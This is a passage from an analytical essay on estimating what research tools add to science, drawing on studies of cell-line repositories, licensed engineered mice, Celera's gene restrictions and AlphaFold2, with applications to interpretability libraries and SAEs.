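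Even a heavy user may be able to replace its tools. But Neuronpedia replaced its own in 2026, with help from AI coding tools and with existing engines to check its results against. This would have been much harder in 2023, when the site was starting out, and a tool's value depends on what was possible when people adopted it.

### Essential, time-saving and incidental uses

After listing a tool's uses, evaluators should sort them by how much each user needed it. A use is essential if, without the tool, the project could not have gone ahead or would have had to answer a different question. It is time-saving if the user would have reached the same result more slowly, and incidental if the tool made almost no difference.

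NDIF's shared machines are a good example of essential use. *NDIF* (2026), a conference abstract about the service, points out that most studies of artificial neural networks use small models because computing power is limited. If a university group can't load a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, writing better code won't let it study the model's activations. But if the same group uses NNsight to study a small model on its own machine, it could have done the study without NNsight.

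Cooperation probably saved time in work on circuit tracing, a method of working out which features led to a given output. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes how five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, built on openly released tools. Four teams split the work of developing and testing eleven versions of a component similar to an SAE. Each team could presumably have done some of this alone, but Lin thinks they would have worked more slowly and duplicated each other's work.

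TransformerLens has an example of incidental use among its own dependencies. DepScope lists 22, including tqdm, which draws progress bars. A dependency count gives tqdm the same credit as PyTorch, even though PyTorch does the computing and researchers without tqdm would only have a less attractive progress display.

Whether a tool is essential depends on the user as well as the tool. Nanda wrote TransformerLens partly so that people outside large companies could get into the field, and for some of them it may have been essential.

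Sorting the uses gives the counts the formula needs. Suppose a sample of 50 projects that used the invented library contains 5 essential uses, 25 time-saving ones and 20 incidental ones. At 100 projects a year, that means 10 essential, 50 time-saving and 40 incidental uses a year. With the earlier figures of three weeks saved per use and a delay of 1.5 years, the time-saving uses are worth 225 researcher-weeks. If each essential use adds 11.5 weeks, as the new projects did before, the essential uses are worth about 173 researcher-weeks over the same period, and the incidental uses add nothing.

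The essential uses account for over 40% of the total, but that figure is based on only five of the 50 projects sampled. The true share of projects for which the tool was essential could plausibly be between about 4% and 21%, which would put the value of those uses between 69 and 362 researcher-weeks. If there is only time to check a few cases carefully, they should be the ones that look essential.

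### Discoveries that needed a tool

Alexander Krauss, who studies how science advances, has assembled a lot of evidence that major discoveries nearly always depend on new tools, which might make all this sorting seem fussy. *Predictable serendipity* covers all Nobel Prize discoveries and other major ones from every field and period, so Krauss can't have picked only the discoveries that suit the argument. About one in six reportedly involved a lucky moment. Krauss argues that the new tools behind these had usually appeared shortly before, and that other researchers could have used them to make the same discoveries. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (2025) extends the argument to how new fields begin.

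*The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026) found that the share of papers whose main contribution is a new method, technique or tool rose from about 20% to 40% between 1980 and 2019. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise such papers and applied it to more than 3 million articles from two databases.

The classifier was right more than 93% of the time, and ordinary mistakes can't explain the rise. If it misjudged 7% of papers of each kind, the true shares would be about 15% and 38%, an even larger increase. A change in how researchers describe their work is harder to rule out. Among the most-cited 1% of papers, the share of methods papers grew by 0.11 percentage points a year at first, then by 3.42 points a year between 1988 and 1991. Krauss and colleagues point to cheap computers and new software, but the growth was fast enough that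 the databases may have changed too.

Methods papers, such as those on copying DNA, sequencing it and measuring protein, are especially prominent among the most-cited papers. This is partly because researchers keep citing a method each time they use it, whereas they often stop citing a finding once it reaches the textbooks. The advantage largely disappears among less-cited papers. Methods papers make up between 30% and 50% of the literature at every level of citation, including the bottom 1%.

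None of this shows that a discovery needed a particular toolmaker. Wilhelm Röntgen could not have discovered X-rays in 1895 without a discharge tube, but many other physicists had one, which supports Krauss's view that someone else could have made the discovery. Toolmakers may be replaceable for the same reason. A discharge tube needs a good vacuum pump and skilled glassblowing, and once those existed, several people could have made one.

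The growth in methods papers could even mean that the average toolmaker matters less. If the share of papers that offer new methods doubles, users probably have more alternatives to each method.

Starting from discoveries also leaves out the tools that never led to one. Krauss's data can show what share of major discoveries followed a new tool, but someone deciding whether to build a tool needs to know how likely a new tool is to lead to a major discovery. If 750 discoveries each came from a different tool, they would look the same whether people had made 1,000 such tools, and three quarters had succeeded, or 100,000, and fewer than one in a hundred had.

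Krauss could reply that if discoveries tend to come soon after the tool that made them possible, and rarely before it, then getting the tool earlier should bring the discovery forward, whoever builds it. That seems right, and it may be the main point for a government deciding how much to spend on instruments, since it matters little to such a funder which laboratory would have built a given microscope. Krauss could add that it is worth funding many tools that fail, because one successful microscope may make up for hundreds of them.

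Those replies support spending on tools in general, but they don't help much in estimating what one library changed, because its maker may have brought the tool forward by a month or by ten years. Whether the successes justify the money spent on the failures also depends on how many failures there were, and we can't learn that number from a study of discoveries.

A better test would track every tool that a field released in a given year, from its release onward. Interpretability is small enough for this, and the list would include tools that few people remember, such as the game that Neuronpedia began with in 2023. Players wrote explanations of what individual neurons do. The game collected more than 10,000 explanations, and by Lin's account half of them scored better than GPT-4's. Neuronpedia closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question.

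## Measuring what access to research materials adds: cell lines, mice and genes

Even a carefully sorted list of uses can't show whether a tool improved its users' work. If papers that use a library receive twice as many citations as papers that don't, the library may have helped, or stronger groups may have been quicker to adopt it. The second explanation is a selection effect, and toolmakers add to it when they support topics that people already want to study.

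An experiment could measure what access to a tool adds by giving the tool to some projects at random. Economists have instead looked for cases in which access to a research material changed for reasons unrelated to its quality. Three especially useful cases from biology involve cell lines, engineered mice and human genes. In all three, the material already existed and only access changed, so the results are evidence about the value of releasing a tool rather than creating it.

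### Cell lines that moved to a public repository

Biologists who want to build on a published result often need the same cells its authors used. They can ask the authors, who may not want to help a rival and may unknowingly send contaminated cells. Or they can order from a biological resource centre, a public repository that checks, stores and distributes living materials. The largest is the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), which holds more than a million of these materials.

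ATCC links each material to the article that first described it. In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011), Furman and Stern used citations to those articles to estimate what the repository adds. They matched 108 articles linked to ATCC materials with 108 control articles from the same journals and years, on the most similar topics they could find. The linked articles averaged 11.1 citations a year, and the controls averaged 3.5.

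We can't attribute that whole gap to the repository, because popular materials are more likely to end up in one. So Furman and Stern chose materials that had moved to ATCC for reasons other than popularity. The Salk Institute gave up a collection of tumour immunology cells under funding pressure, and Sloan-Kettering gave up a bank of human tumour cells for similar reasons. A third collection moved in 1994, when the scientist who ran it, Adi Gazdar, left the National Cancer Institute for a university. Scientists could already obtain cells from all three collections before the moves, but only through the laboratories that kept them.

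### Difference-in-differences, step by step

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a group that gained access with the change in a similar group that did not. Suppose that the citations per article each year were as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Articles whose materials moved | 8 | 9 |
| Control articles | 4 | 3 |

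After the move, the linked articles receive three times as many citations as the controls, but they already received twice as many before it. Comparing the linked articles only with their own past gives a gain of one citation in eight, which is too low, because articles usually lose citations as they age. The controls show how much. They kept three quarters of their citations, so the linked articles should have fallen from 8 to 6. They received 9, which is a boost of 50%:

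$$\text{boost} = \frac{\text{linked after} / \text{linked before}}{\text{control after} / \text{control before}} - 1 = \frac{9/8}{3/4} - 1 = 0.5$$

The threefold gap is therefore a selection effect of 2 multiplied by an access effect of 1.5.

Subtracting instead of dividing gives a smaller boost. The controls lost one citation each, so the linked articles should have fallen to 7, and 9 is 29% more than 7. Proportions make more sense here because a heavily cited article has more citations to lose. Both calculations assume that the two groups would have changed alike if no materials had moved.

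Furman and Stern apply the same idea to 4,857 yearly observations. In simplified form, their main model is

$$\text{expected citations} = \exp(\gamma_i + \beta_t + \delta_a + \psi_W W + \psi P)$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the usual level for article $i$, $\beta_t$ allows for the calendar year and $\delta_a$ for the article's age. $W$ equals 1 in the year of the transfer and the years on either side of it, when some scientists had already heard the news and ATCC was still processing some of the cells. $P$ equals 1 in all later years. The boost is $e^{\psi} - 1$, so their estimate of 0.81 for $\psi$ means 125% more citations.

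### How large the boost was

In the version of the model that estimates both effects, linked articles received 112% more citations than their controls regardless of the move, and a further 71% after it. Multiplied together, the two effects give linked articles about 3.6 times as many citations as their controls after the move, mostly because of selection. Furman and Stern point out that the 112% applies only to this sample, because they picked both groups of articles for a purpose.

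The size of the boost depends on what the model allows for:

| Version of the model | Boost after the move |
|---|---|
| Compares each linked article with its control | 71% |
| Allows for each article's own usual level | 125% |
| Also allows linked articles to age differently | 68% |
| Uses only the linked articles, with no controls | 58–63% |

Furman and Stern give a range of 57% to 135%, though the highest main estimate in their tables is 125%. The lower figures are safer, because articles about useful cells might have stayed in use longer than the controls even without a repository. But these figures are imprecise. The 68% estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level, so the true boost could be close to nothing or well over 100%.

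If the cells had moved because interest in them was growing, citations would have been rising beforehand. Citations show no clear rise in the nine years before the move, apart from a small and noisy one shortly before the transfer period. After the move, the boost to citations was about 40% at first and more than 125% ten years later. That growth might reflect the repository's care in preserving the cells, or that the articles were slow to age, and the data can't separate the two.

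A more serious weakness is that the 108 articles come from only three events, and 102 of them belong to the two collections that moved in the early 1980s. Anything else that made tumour cells more popular in those years could be mistaken for an effect of the repository, although the controls on similar topics should remove some of this bias.

The estimate may also be too low, because it assumes that the old collections would have carried on as before without the move. Two of them were short of money, and their cells might have become unavailable. If so, the move was worth more than estimated.

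### Whether scientists only switched materials

Citations can rise without any extra research if scientists cite the article named in the ATCC catalogue instead of another about the same cells, or use the deposited cells instead of similar ones. Furman and Stern tested for this by looking at the most closely related article by the same authors. Its citations should have fallen if scientists were switching, but they rose by 75%.

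This is good evidence against the simplest kinds of switching. It doesn't rule out that cells from other laboratories lost users, because the test covers only the original authors' work.

The citations also came from a wider range of places. The number of institutions citing an article for the first time rose by 98%, and the number of new countries by 91%. Citations from papers spanning several subjects rose by more than 150%, while those from papers in a single subject fell by 27%. Furman and Stern suggest that certified cells matter most in complex projects, where uncertainty about a material does more damage. That seems plausible, but it does not explain why single-subject citations fell, since easier access should not have discouraged simple projects.

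The boost was smallest, at 49%, for articles in the most cited quarter before the move, and was 143% for those in the second-lowest quarter. Scientists probably already knew and trusted the famous cells and had ways of getting them. A toolmaker could easily make the mistake of supporting only what is already popular.

### The cost of an extra citation

Furman and Stern then compared two ways of spending research money, depositing the materials behind an existing article or paying for a new study. They put the cost of a deposit at $10,000, the top of the range in a survey, and used the 68% boost (67.7% before rounding). For new research they used $2,887 per citation, based on the lowest figure they had, which came from top-ten biology departments. All three choices make deposits look worse. The cost of an extra citation is then

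$$\frac{\$10{,}000}{0.677 \times \text{citations expected without the deposit}}$$

| Article whose material enters the repository | Citations expected in five years | Extra citations | Cost of each | Times cheaper than new research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a biology department outside the top ten | 14.3 | 9.7 | $1,033 | 2.8 |
| From a top-ten biology department | 24.6 | 16.7 | $600 | 4.8 |
| Average article in the study, controls included | about 45 | 30.1 | $332 | 8.7 |
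| Average linked article in the study | about 60 | 41.0 | $244 | 11.8 |

(The paper gives 60 expected citations for both of the last two rows, but its other figures imply about 45 for the third.)

MIT News' *How research goes viral* reported that repositories make citations ten times cheaper. That is close to the result for the study's own linked articles, but those were unusually well cited. For ordinary articles, three to five times cheaper is a better estimate, and even that may be too high. If the boost in the first five years is only 40%, as the yearly estimates suggest for the period just after a move, the figure in the first row falls from 2.8 to 1.7.

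Users also pay an average price of $223 for the cells. If every extra citation came from a separate purchase, and the whole price counted as a cost to science, the cost in the last row would nearly double to $467. That is still about one-sixth the cost of new research.

The comparison applies to the next dollar spent, not the whole budget, because a deposit only adds value by making an existing discovery easier to use. Returns would also fall as repositories took in less popular materials. By the same formula, a deposit is no longer the cheaper option if the article would have received fewer than about five citations in five years without the deposit.

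Citations are also a poor measure of value, because a study that cures a disease or corrects a mistake can have the same citation count as one that does neither. However, the method is biased against deposits in one way. For a deposit, it counts only the citations beyond those the article would have received anyway, but for new research it counts every citation, including those that would otherwise have gone to a similar paper.

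So the study is fairly good evidence that American biology spent too little on access in this period. It is much weaker evidence that toolmakers in general add more than discoverers, because ATCC did not make the cells and the study does not estimate how soon another repository would have taken them.

### Mice that DuPont's licences had kept from many laboratories

The increase in citations from new institutions suggests that access changes who does the research. A larger study of engineered mice tests this more directly. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of altering a mouse's genes. Onco mice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let researchers switch a gene off in one kind of tissue. DuPont's licence required yearly reports on the research, restricted the sharing of mice between colleagues and entitled DuPont to a share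 of revenue from any resulting product. Researchers could develop a new mouse instead, but this took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patents.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in 1998 and Onco mice in 1999. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics then needed only a one-page form and a small fee to use the mice. Knock-out mice, which lack a particular gene, were a natural control group because access to them didn't change, as the University of Utah never enforced its patent on the method.

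In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) tracked citations to the articles that introduced 2,171 mice. The agreements opened access to 130 of these, 28 of them Cre-lox and 102 Onco, while the rest were 1,895 knock-out mice and 146 with natural mutations. The team used the same method as Furman and Stern, one of whom worked on both studies, and found that citations for the newly opened mice rose by 30% compared with the others. The increase was 22% in the first three years after a two-year transition, and 43% after that.

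Most of the growth came from newcomers:

| Citations to the newly opened mice | From those new to the mouse | From those that had cited it before |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institutions | +27% | +13% |
| Keywords describing the research | +26% | −8% (not significant) |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |

The keywords are the best evidence that research took new directions, because an indexing service chose them, not the authors. They are still a rough measure, since a new keyword can reflect a new disease or just a new technique. Newcomers can also become regular users. In the later period, citations from senior authors who had cited a mouse before were up by 22%, a significant increase.

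The two agreements removed different obstacles. No repository supplied Cre-lox mice before 1998, and opening access to them raised their citations in basic research journals by 120%, with no change in applied journals. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier of research mice, had already been distributing Onco mice in defiance of DuPont, so the main change for those mice was that researchers no longer risked a dispute over a commercial product. Citations to Onco mice rose by 57% in applied journals and did not change significantly in basic ones. These results fit the terms of the agreements well, although the 120% estimate is large and rests on only 28 Cre-lox mice.

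Researchers may simply have switched from knock-out mice to the newly opened mice. The opened mice received roughly 1,700 citations a year in total, and the knock-out mice about 40,000. Even if every extra citation had come from a study that would otherwise have used a knock-out mouse, citations to knock-out mice would have fallen by only about 1%, too little for the comparison to detect. So the study shows that researchers used the opened mice more and in new ways, but not that they did more research in total.

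Opening access to a tool might also discourage people from making new ones. In the published version of their study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice. But the people creating them were mostly academics who wanted to use the mice, and a company that made its money selling mice might have reacted differently.

The earlier formula for a tool's value is weakest for newcomers, who belong in its separate term for new projects. The mouse study suggests that this term can be large, but we can't tell from citations what the newcomers would have done instead.

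### Genes under Celera's restrictions

A simple comparison exaggerates the value of access to human genes, as it does with cell lines. The publicly funded Human Genome Project and the company Celera both sequenced human DNA and published drafts in 2001. The public project gave its data away. Celera let academics use its data for non-commercial research, but it restricted sharing and required a licence for commercial use. Drug companies paid Celera $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Celera's restrictions on a gene lasted only until the public project sequenced it too, and by 2003 the public project had sequenced all of them.

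Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared 1,682 genes that were temporarily under Celera's restrictions with 2,851 others sequenced in 2001. By 2009 the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, against 2.1 for the others. Diagnostic tests used 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

Part of this gap predated Celera's restrictions. The public project had targeted genes with known medical importance, so the genes that only Celera had sequenced were less promising on average. Williams counted the publications about each gene from 1970 to 2000 and found that the Celera genes already had fewer. Controlling for those earlier publications cut the estimated loss from 0.88 publications per gene to 0.33. The estimated loss in diagnostic tests fell proportionally less, from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4.

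Williams also compared each gene before and after the restrictions ended. Publications rose as soon as a gene became public and stayed higher. The restrictions appeared to have reduced publications by about 0.11 per gene per year.

The best-controlled comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications about a gene did not predict the year in which it was resequenced. Publication rates in the two groups soon converged, but the later group still lagged in how many of its genes researchers had linked to a trait or disease. Williams could not rule out a simple pattern in which each additional year of restrictions permanently set back research on a gene by one year.

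This matches the assumption behind the formula $V = w \times D$, that a year's delay loses a year's value and the field neither catches up nor falls further behind. The evidence is modest, because the gap between the groups was statistically significant in only some years, but such direct evidence about delay is rare.

Williams estimates that later research and products fell by 20% to 30% overall. The estimates for publications alone vary more, from about 12% of the average with the fullest set of controls to 45% when each gene is compared with itself over time. Williams acknowledges that researchers may have moved to other genes, in which case the loss to science as a whole was smaller.

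Williams takes Celera's entry as given and measures only the effect of its restrictions, so Celera may still have done more good than harm overall. After the company announced its plans in 1998, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. If Celera's restrictions delayed research on 1,682 genes by a year or two, speeding up research on all 27,882 known genes by a few months would probably have outweighed the loss.

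### What carries over to SAEs and software libraries

The three studies give reason to expect that openly releasing a research tool will bring in people who would not otherwise have used it. But DuPont's restrictions were legal, so an agreement could remove them almost at once. In interpretability, the obstacles are more often skill and computing power, and a release removes only some of them. For example, someone who downloads an SAE from Gemma Scope still has to run the model it was trained on.

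Certification works less well for SAEs than for cell lines. ATCC can test whether cells are correctly labelled. Checking that a downloaded SAE is an exact copy is even easier, but it does not show that the SAE's features mean what people think they mean. Because there is no agreed measure of an SAE's quality, people may trust one released by a well-known laboratory as they would a certified cell line, even though it has passed no comparable test. A software library is easier to check than an SAE because its maintainers can compare its outputs with those of the original model.

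Preservation also matters differently for biological materials and AI research tools. ATCC kept a heat-loving microbe from the hot springs of Yellowstone that had no obvious practical use. More than 15 years after the microbe was discovered, Kary Mullis used it to develop the standard method of copying DNA, and he later won a Nobel Prize. An SAE file will also last for decades if someone stores it, but it fits only one model, and most researchers will have moved on to newer models long before then. A set of SAEs is therefore unlikely to provide a boost that is still growing after ten years. This is more plausible for a model suite such as Pythia, whose usefulness doesn't depend on the models being recent. Software libraries need continual work because an old copy of the code can't load new kinds of model.

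Software differs from cell lines most in how it is copied. A repository has to grow, test and ship each batch of cells, and a laboratory that passes its own cells to a colleague may pass on a contaminant. Copies of software cost almost nothing and are identical to the original, so an official release costs much less per use than a deposit of cells. But this also makes informal sharing a better alternative for software than for cells, so the official release may add less.

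Difference-in-differences is harder to apply to a general library, which becomes available for most models at once and leaves no control group. One solution is to use the dates on which a library began to support particular models. Maintainers usually start with the popular ones, which brings back the selection effect, but they sometimes support a little-used model only because it shares a design with a popular one. A study could then compare research on that model with research on similar models that the library didn't yet support. It would also have to count research on all the models together, because researchers can switch between open models far more easily than they can replace a colony of mice.

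## Measuring what a freely released tool changes: AlphaFold

AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, became available to everyone at once, as a general software library does. But it gave biologists far more new information about some proteins than about others, and economists can use that difference to estimate what its release changed.

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape affects what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Reading the order of the amino acids is cheap, but working out the shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the amino acid order. In a long-running blind contest to predict protein shapes, the winners rarely scored above 40 out of 100 up to 2016. AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, which is about as accurate as an experiment.

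In July 2021, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and 365,000 predicted protein structures for free. A year later the collection covered more than 200 million proteins. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) treat the release as a natural experiment. They use an expert-curated database of about 570,000 proteins, only 8% of which had an experimental structure when the predictions came out. A prediction added little for those proteins and much more for the other 92%, although some of the latter had close relatives whose shapes biologists already knew. Earlier experiments had already determined which group each protein belonged to, so nobody could choose it.

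### What happened to the experiments

Biologists kept doing expensive experiments to determine protein structures after AlphaFold was released, although one might have expected them to stop. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 experimental structures that researchers deposited in the main public archive between 2017 and early 2024, and the rate hardly changed after the release. The completion of older projects cannot fully explain this, since by the end of the period more than 60% of deposits used data collected after July 2021. The leading journals also kept publishing about as many of these structures as before.

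Some structural biologists may prefer the work they trained for, but the predictions also leave things out. AlphaFold2 typically gives a protein's default shape, while researchers often want to know the shape it takes when a drug or another protein binds to it. Hill and Stein cite a careful check of about 100 structures, which found that around 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold2 had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. Berkeley Lab, which took part in that check, describes the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" that still need experiments to confirm the details.

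Experimenters did use the predictions, mostly as templates. In the most common technique, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the protein's shape. This is easier if they start from a template, such as the known shape of a similar protein. Among proteins with no similar solved protein, the share of structures solved from a template rose by 21 percentage points after the release, from just under half. By early 2024, more than half of the templates used for proteins without a close solved relative were AlphaFold2 predictions.

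So AlphaFold2 mainly complemented experiments by making them more productive, rather than replacing them. This affects how to value it. Google DeepMind (2025) states that producing the 200 million structures by experiment would have taken hundreds of millions of years. At $100,000 each, they would have cost $20 trillion. That figure has the same flaw as the $8.8 trillion estimate for open-source software, because biologists would have done without most of the structures.

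### More research on the newly predicted proteins

Hill and Stein then looked at other protein research, such as studies of what proteins do and how they contribute to disease. Before the release, the numbers of papers on solved and unsolved proteins had followed similar trends. Afterward, papers on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on solved ones, depending on how papers about several proteins are counted. By 2024 the relative rise was 35% to 40%. The estimate fell to between 7% and 17% when Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if a fairly distant relative had been solved, but that definition puts many proteins that did gain information into the control group.

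One of these papers came from a laboratory studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. The team knew that a protein on the egg was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. A predicted structure for a little-known sperm protein led them to suspect that it joined with two others to form what the egg protein recognises, and their experiments supported the idea. Hill says in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) that without the prediction the team would have had to wait for someone else's breakthrough.

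It is less clear that AlphaFold2 caused the whole rise. By 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers on solved ones did, which is consistent with AlphaFold2 causing the rise. But only about 2% of all protein papers cited them, so the share among papers on unsolved proteins must be below 3%. If AlphaFold2 caused all of the 2024 shift, it led to at least one in seven of the papers on unsolved proteins. Citations undercount its influence, because researchers often don't cite the tools they use and some will have followed up other people's papers that used the predictions. Even so, the difference between 3% and one in seven is large enough that something else may have contributed.

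AlphaFold2's public database left out the very shortest proteins, so Hill and Stein also compared unsolved proteins just above and below the length cutoff. Research on those with predicted structures grew far more, but by 2024 the plausible range for the difference ran from 2 to 200 times. This supports the claim that predictions led to research, but does little to establish how much.

### Why a relative rise is not a net gain

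As with the engineered mice, researchers may only have switched, so a relative rise of 22%, the middle estimate, need not mean more research in total. Before the release, the solved proteins attracted about 56 of every 100 papers, despite being only 8% of the proteins. Two very different outcomes then produce the same estimate:

| | Papers on solved proteins | Papers on unsolved proteins | Total |
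|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| After it, if all the added papers are extra research | 56 | 54 | 110 |
| After it, if researchers only switched proteins | 51 | 49 | 100 |

The raw counts don't show which is closer. The number of recorded papers fell after 2021, by about 39% for solved proteins and 26% for unsolved ones, probably in large part because the curators take years to add recent work.

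Switching can still be worthwhile if researchers can learn more from a little-studied protein than from a famous one. The estimate could also be too low, since it misses any benefit that was equal for solved and unsolved proteins. But a toolmaker who reports the 22% as added science is assuming that the second row of the table applies.

In *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, Yu comes closer to measuring AlphaFold's total effect by comparing structural biologists with other life scientists. The structural biologists published no more than before, but their new projects received 10% more citations. This suggests that what they worked on, or how much attention it got, changed more than how much they produced.

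### What changed for the people who used it

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) instead followed the tool's users in *AI in Science*, a study for the Innovation Growth Lab. They assembled nearly 5 million publications, along with patents, clinical articles and deposited structures. They tracked researchers and laboratories before and after their first citation of AlphaFold2, and matched them with others in structural biology who had similar fields, locations and publication records. They did the same for those who cited three other groups of prominent work: other AI methods, protein prediction without AI, and other advances in structural biology.

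| Change linked to AlphaFold2, compared with the baseline | Researchers | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental structures deposited | +45% | +27% |
| First structures of a protein | +49% | +44% |
| Publications | +2.5% | +5.1% (weakly significant) |
| Citations received | +8.1% | +10.4% |
| Citations from patents | +22.6% | +34.2% |
| Citations from clinical articles | not significant | not significant |

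Google DeepMind supported this work, and Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in Science* describes it as commissioned. The lab kept control of the methods and conclusions and published its code. I would still give more weight to Hill and Stein, mainly because of the two studies' designs. Researchers decide when to start citing AlphaFold2, and someone beginning a large project on a protein's structure has an obvious reason to cite it. The project could then explain both the citation and the later deposits.

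The three comparison groups deal with part of this problem. If keen adopters of any new method deposit more structures, people who took up the other methods should also have deposited more, and mostly they didn't. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that this doesn't establish causation.

The 45% increase may be compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 belonged to papers citing AlphaFold2. If the researchers who deposited those structures deposited 45% more than they otherwise would have, the overall total would be only about 7% higher, which is easy to miss in noisy quarterly counts.

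Both studies found that experiments continued and that AlphaFold2 was associated with more work on less familiar proteins. Neither found a clear gain in work close to patient care. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers connected to AlphaFold2 were about twice as likely to receive a clinical citation, but they found no significant increase for the researchers and laboratories using it. Their most positive applied result was an increase in patent citations, though for individual researchers it was similar to the increase for other AI and protein-prediction methods.

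They also report that almost 681,000 publications cite AlphaFold2 directly or through a chain of other papers. This count is very weak evidence of its effect. The same procedure gives between 525,000 and 612,000 for each of the three comparison groups, and about 94% of the publications counted for AlphaFold2 don't cite it directly.

### Disagreement over unfamiliar proteins

Researchers disagree about whether experimenters turned to new proteins. Sun and colleagues found that the share of experimental work going to novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling around the time of the release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found almost the opposite. For proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts confidently along their whole length, deposits rose by 41% and follow-up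 structures of already solved proteins by 64%, but first structures did not increase. The new first structures were also closer to familiar ones.

Both results depend on an assumption about what would have happened without AlphaFold2. Sun and colleagues assume the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line, but it might have levelled off anyway. Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, so their 41% is again a relative figure and could include experiments that moved from one kind to the other. A large move toward well-predicted proteins should have raised the average prediction confidence of newly deposited structures, but Hill and Stein found that it fell by about a point. The evidence doesn't yet show whether AlphaFold2 drew experimenters toward easier questions.

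### The next scarce step

Many people expected AlphaFold2 to speed up the search for drugs. Early in that search, researchers test whether small molecules bind to a protein. Hill and Stein found no significant rise in published tests of this kind on proteins whose structures were previously unsolved.

Although no rise was detected, drug research could have grown as much as basic research did. The estimate is an increase of 2%, with a 95% range from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. Drug companies also keep many of their tests private. But the unsolved proteins accounted for only about 16% of the recorded tests before the release, so even a 34% rise would have added about 5% to the total.

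A likely reason is that a drug developer needs to know more than a protein's shape. Someone first has to show that the protein matters in a disease, which takes experiments on cells and animals. Hill told Kellogg Insight that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that fully automating any single task would not meaningfully change its pace.

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, and finding the shape of its target takes one of them. A tool that makes this step instant shortens the process by at most a twelfth, however many people use it. The gain can be smaller still if a later step has a backlog. If laboratories can check 50 proteins a year for a role in disease and already have 500 good candidates, knowing the shapes of 5,000 more won't let them check more each year, though it may help them choose better candidates.

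This is how AlphaFold2 can have more than 3 million users, by Google DeepMind's count, but only small measured gains so far at the end of the process. It also means that the saving per use, $s$, must be estimated carefully. An hour saved counts in full only if the researcher can spend it on something else useful. Hill expects people to move their effort to the remaining bottlenecks. If they do, the saving is real but arrives late. And if a later tool makes the disease experiments cheap, the predictions will become more valuable without anyone improving them.

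Gemma Scope may be in a similar position. Finding out what one of its features represents, and whether it affects the model's behaviour, takes much longer than downloading it. A tool that made those checks quick could add more value than millions of extra features. For the zebrafish team, by contrast, the missing protein shape was what held up the work, and one prediction was enough to provide it.

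### How long the predictions would have taken to arrive without DeepMind

All these studies try to estimate what the predictions changed compared with having no predictions. They don't estimate when another team would have reached the same accuracy, so they help estimate the yearly gain in the formula but not the delay, $D$. They also can't separate the effect of the code from that of the collection of predictions, because both came out in July 2021. With the code alone, other people could have run many of the predictions themselves.

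The length of the delay makes a large difference even over three years. Suppose AlphaFold2 raised research on unsolved proteins by 10% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 38% in 2024, roughly the pattern Hill and Stein found, and that all of this was extra research. By the end of 2024, the gain over having no predictions is 68% of a normal year's work on those proteins. If, without AlphaFold2, another team had released equally good predictions a year later and research had then grown along the same path, the gains would have been 0%, 10% and 20%, or 30% in total. AlphaFold2's counterfactual value by that date would then be 38% of a year's work. With a two-year delay it would be 58%, and with a delay of three years or more, the full 68%.

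## Estimating how soon someone else would have built the tool

The delay, $D$, concerns a release that never happened, so the evidence for it is always indirect. The best clue is usually when rivals appeared. An estimate can go through four steps:

1. List the people who were already working on something similar when the tool came out, including anyone who had built one for private use.
2. Date the first adequate substitute, meaning one that would have served most of the tool's actual users.
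3. Find out whether the makers of that substitute worked independently or copied the original.
4. Price what a newcomer would have needed in labour, computing power and upkeep, and ask who could have paid for it.

The gap between the tool and its first substitute is only a starting point. Developers who copied the original would have taken longer without it. On the other hand, they might have started sooner if the original had not already met the need. So

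$$D = \text{observed gap} + \text{time saved by copying} - \text{time lost because the need had gone}$$

Suppose a rival library appears 24 months after the first one. Its developers saved six months by borrowing the first library's design, but they would have started a year earlier if the first library hadn't existed. The delay is then 24 + 6 − 12 = 18 months. The six months and the year are guesses, and the fourth step helps to keep them reasonable. If a newcomer could have written the tool in a few weeks, a long gap probably means that nobody saw a reason to. If it would have cost millions of dollars, few people could have built it even if they wanted to.

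### Libraries for exposing activations

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Anthropic describes Garcon, its private tool |
| 2022 | TransformerLens |
| May 2023 | nice-hooks, a small open library |
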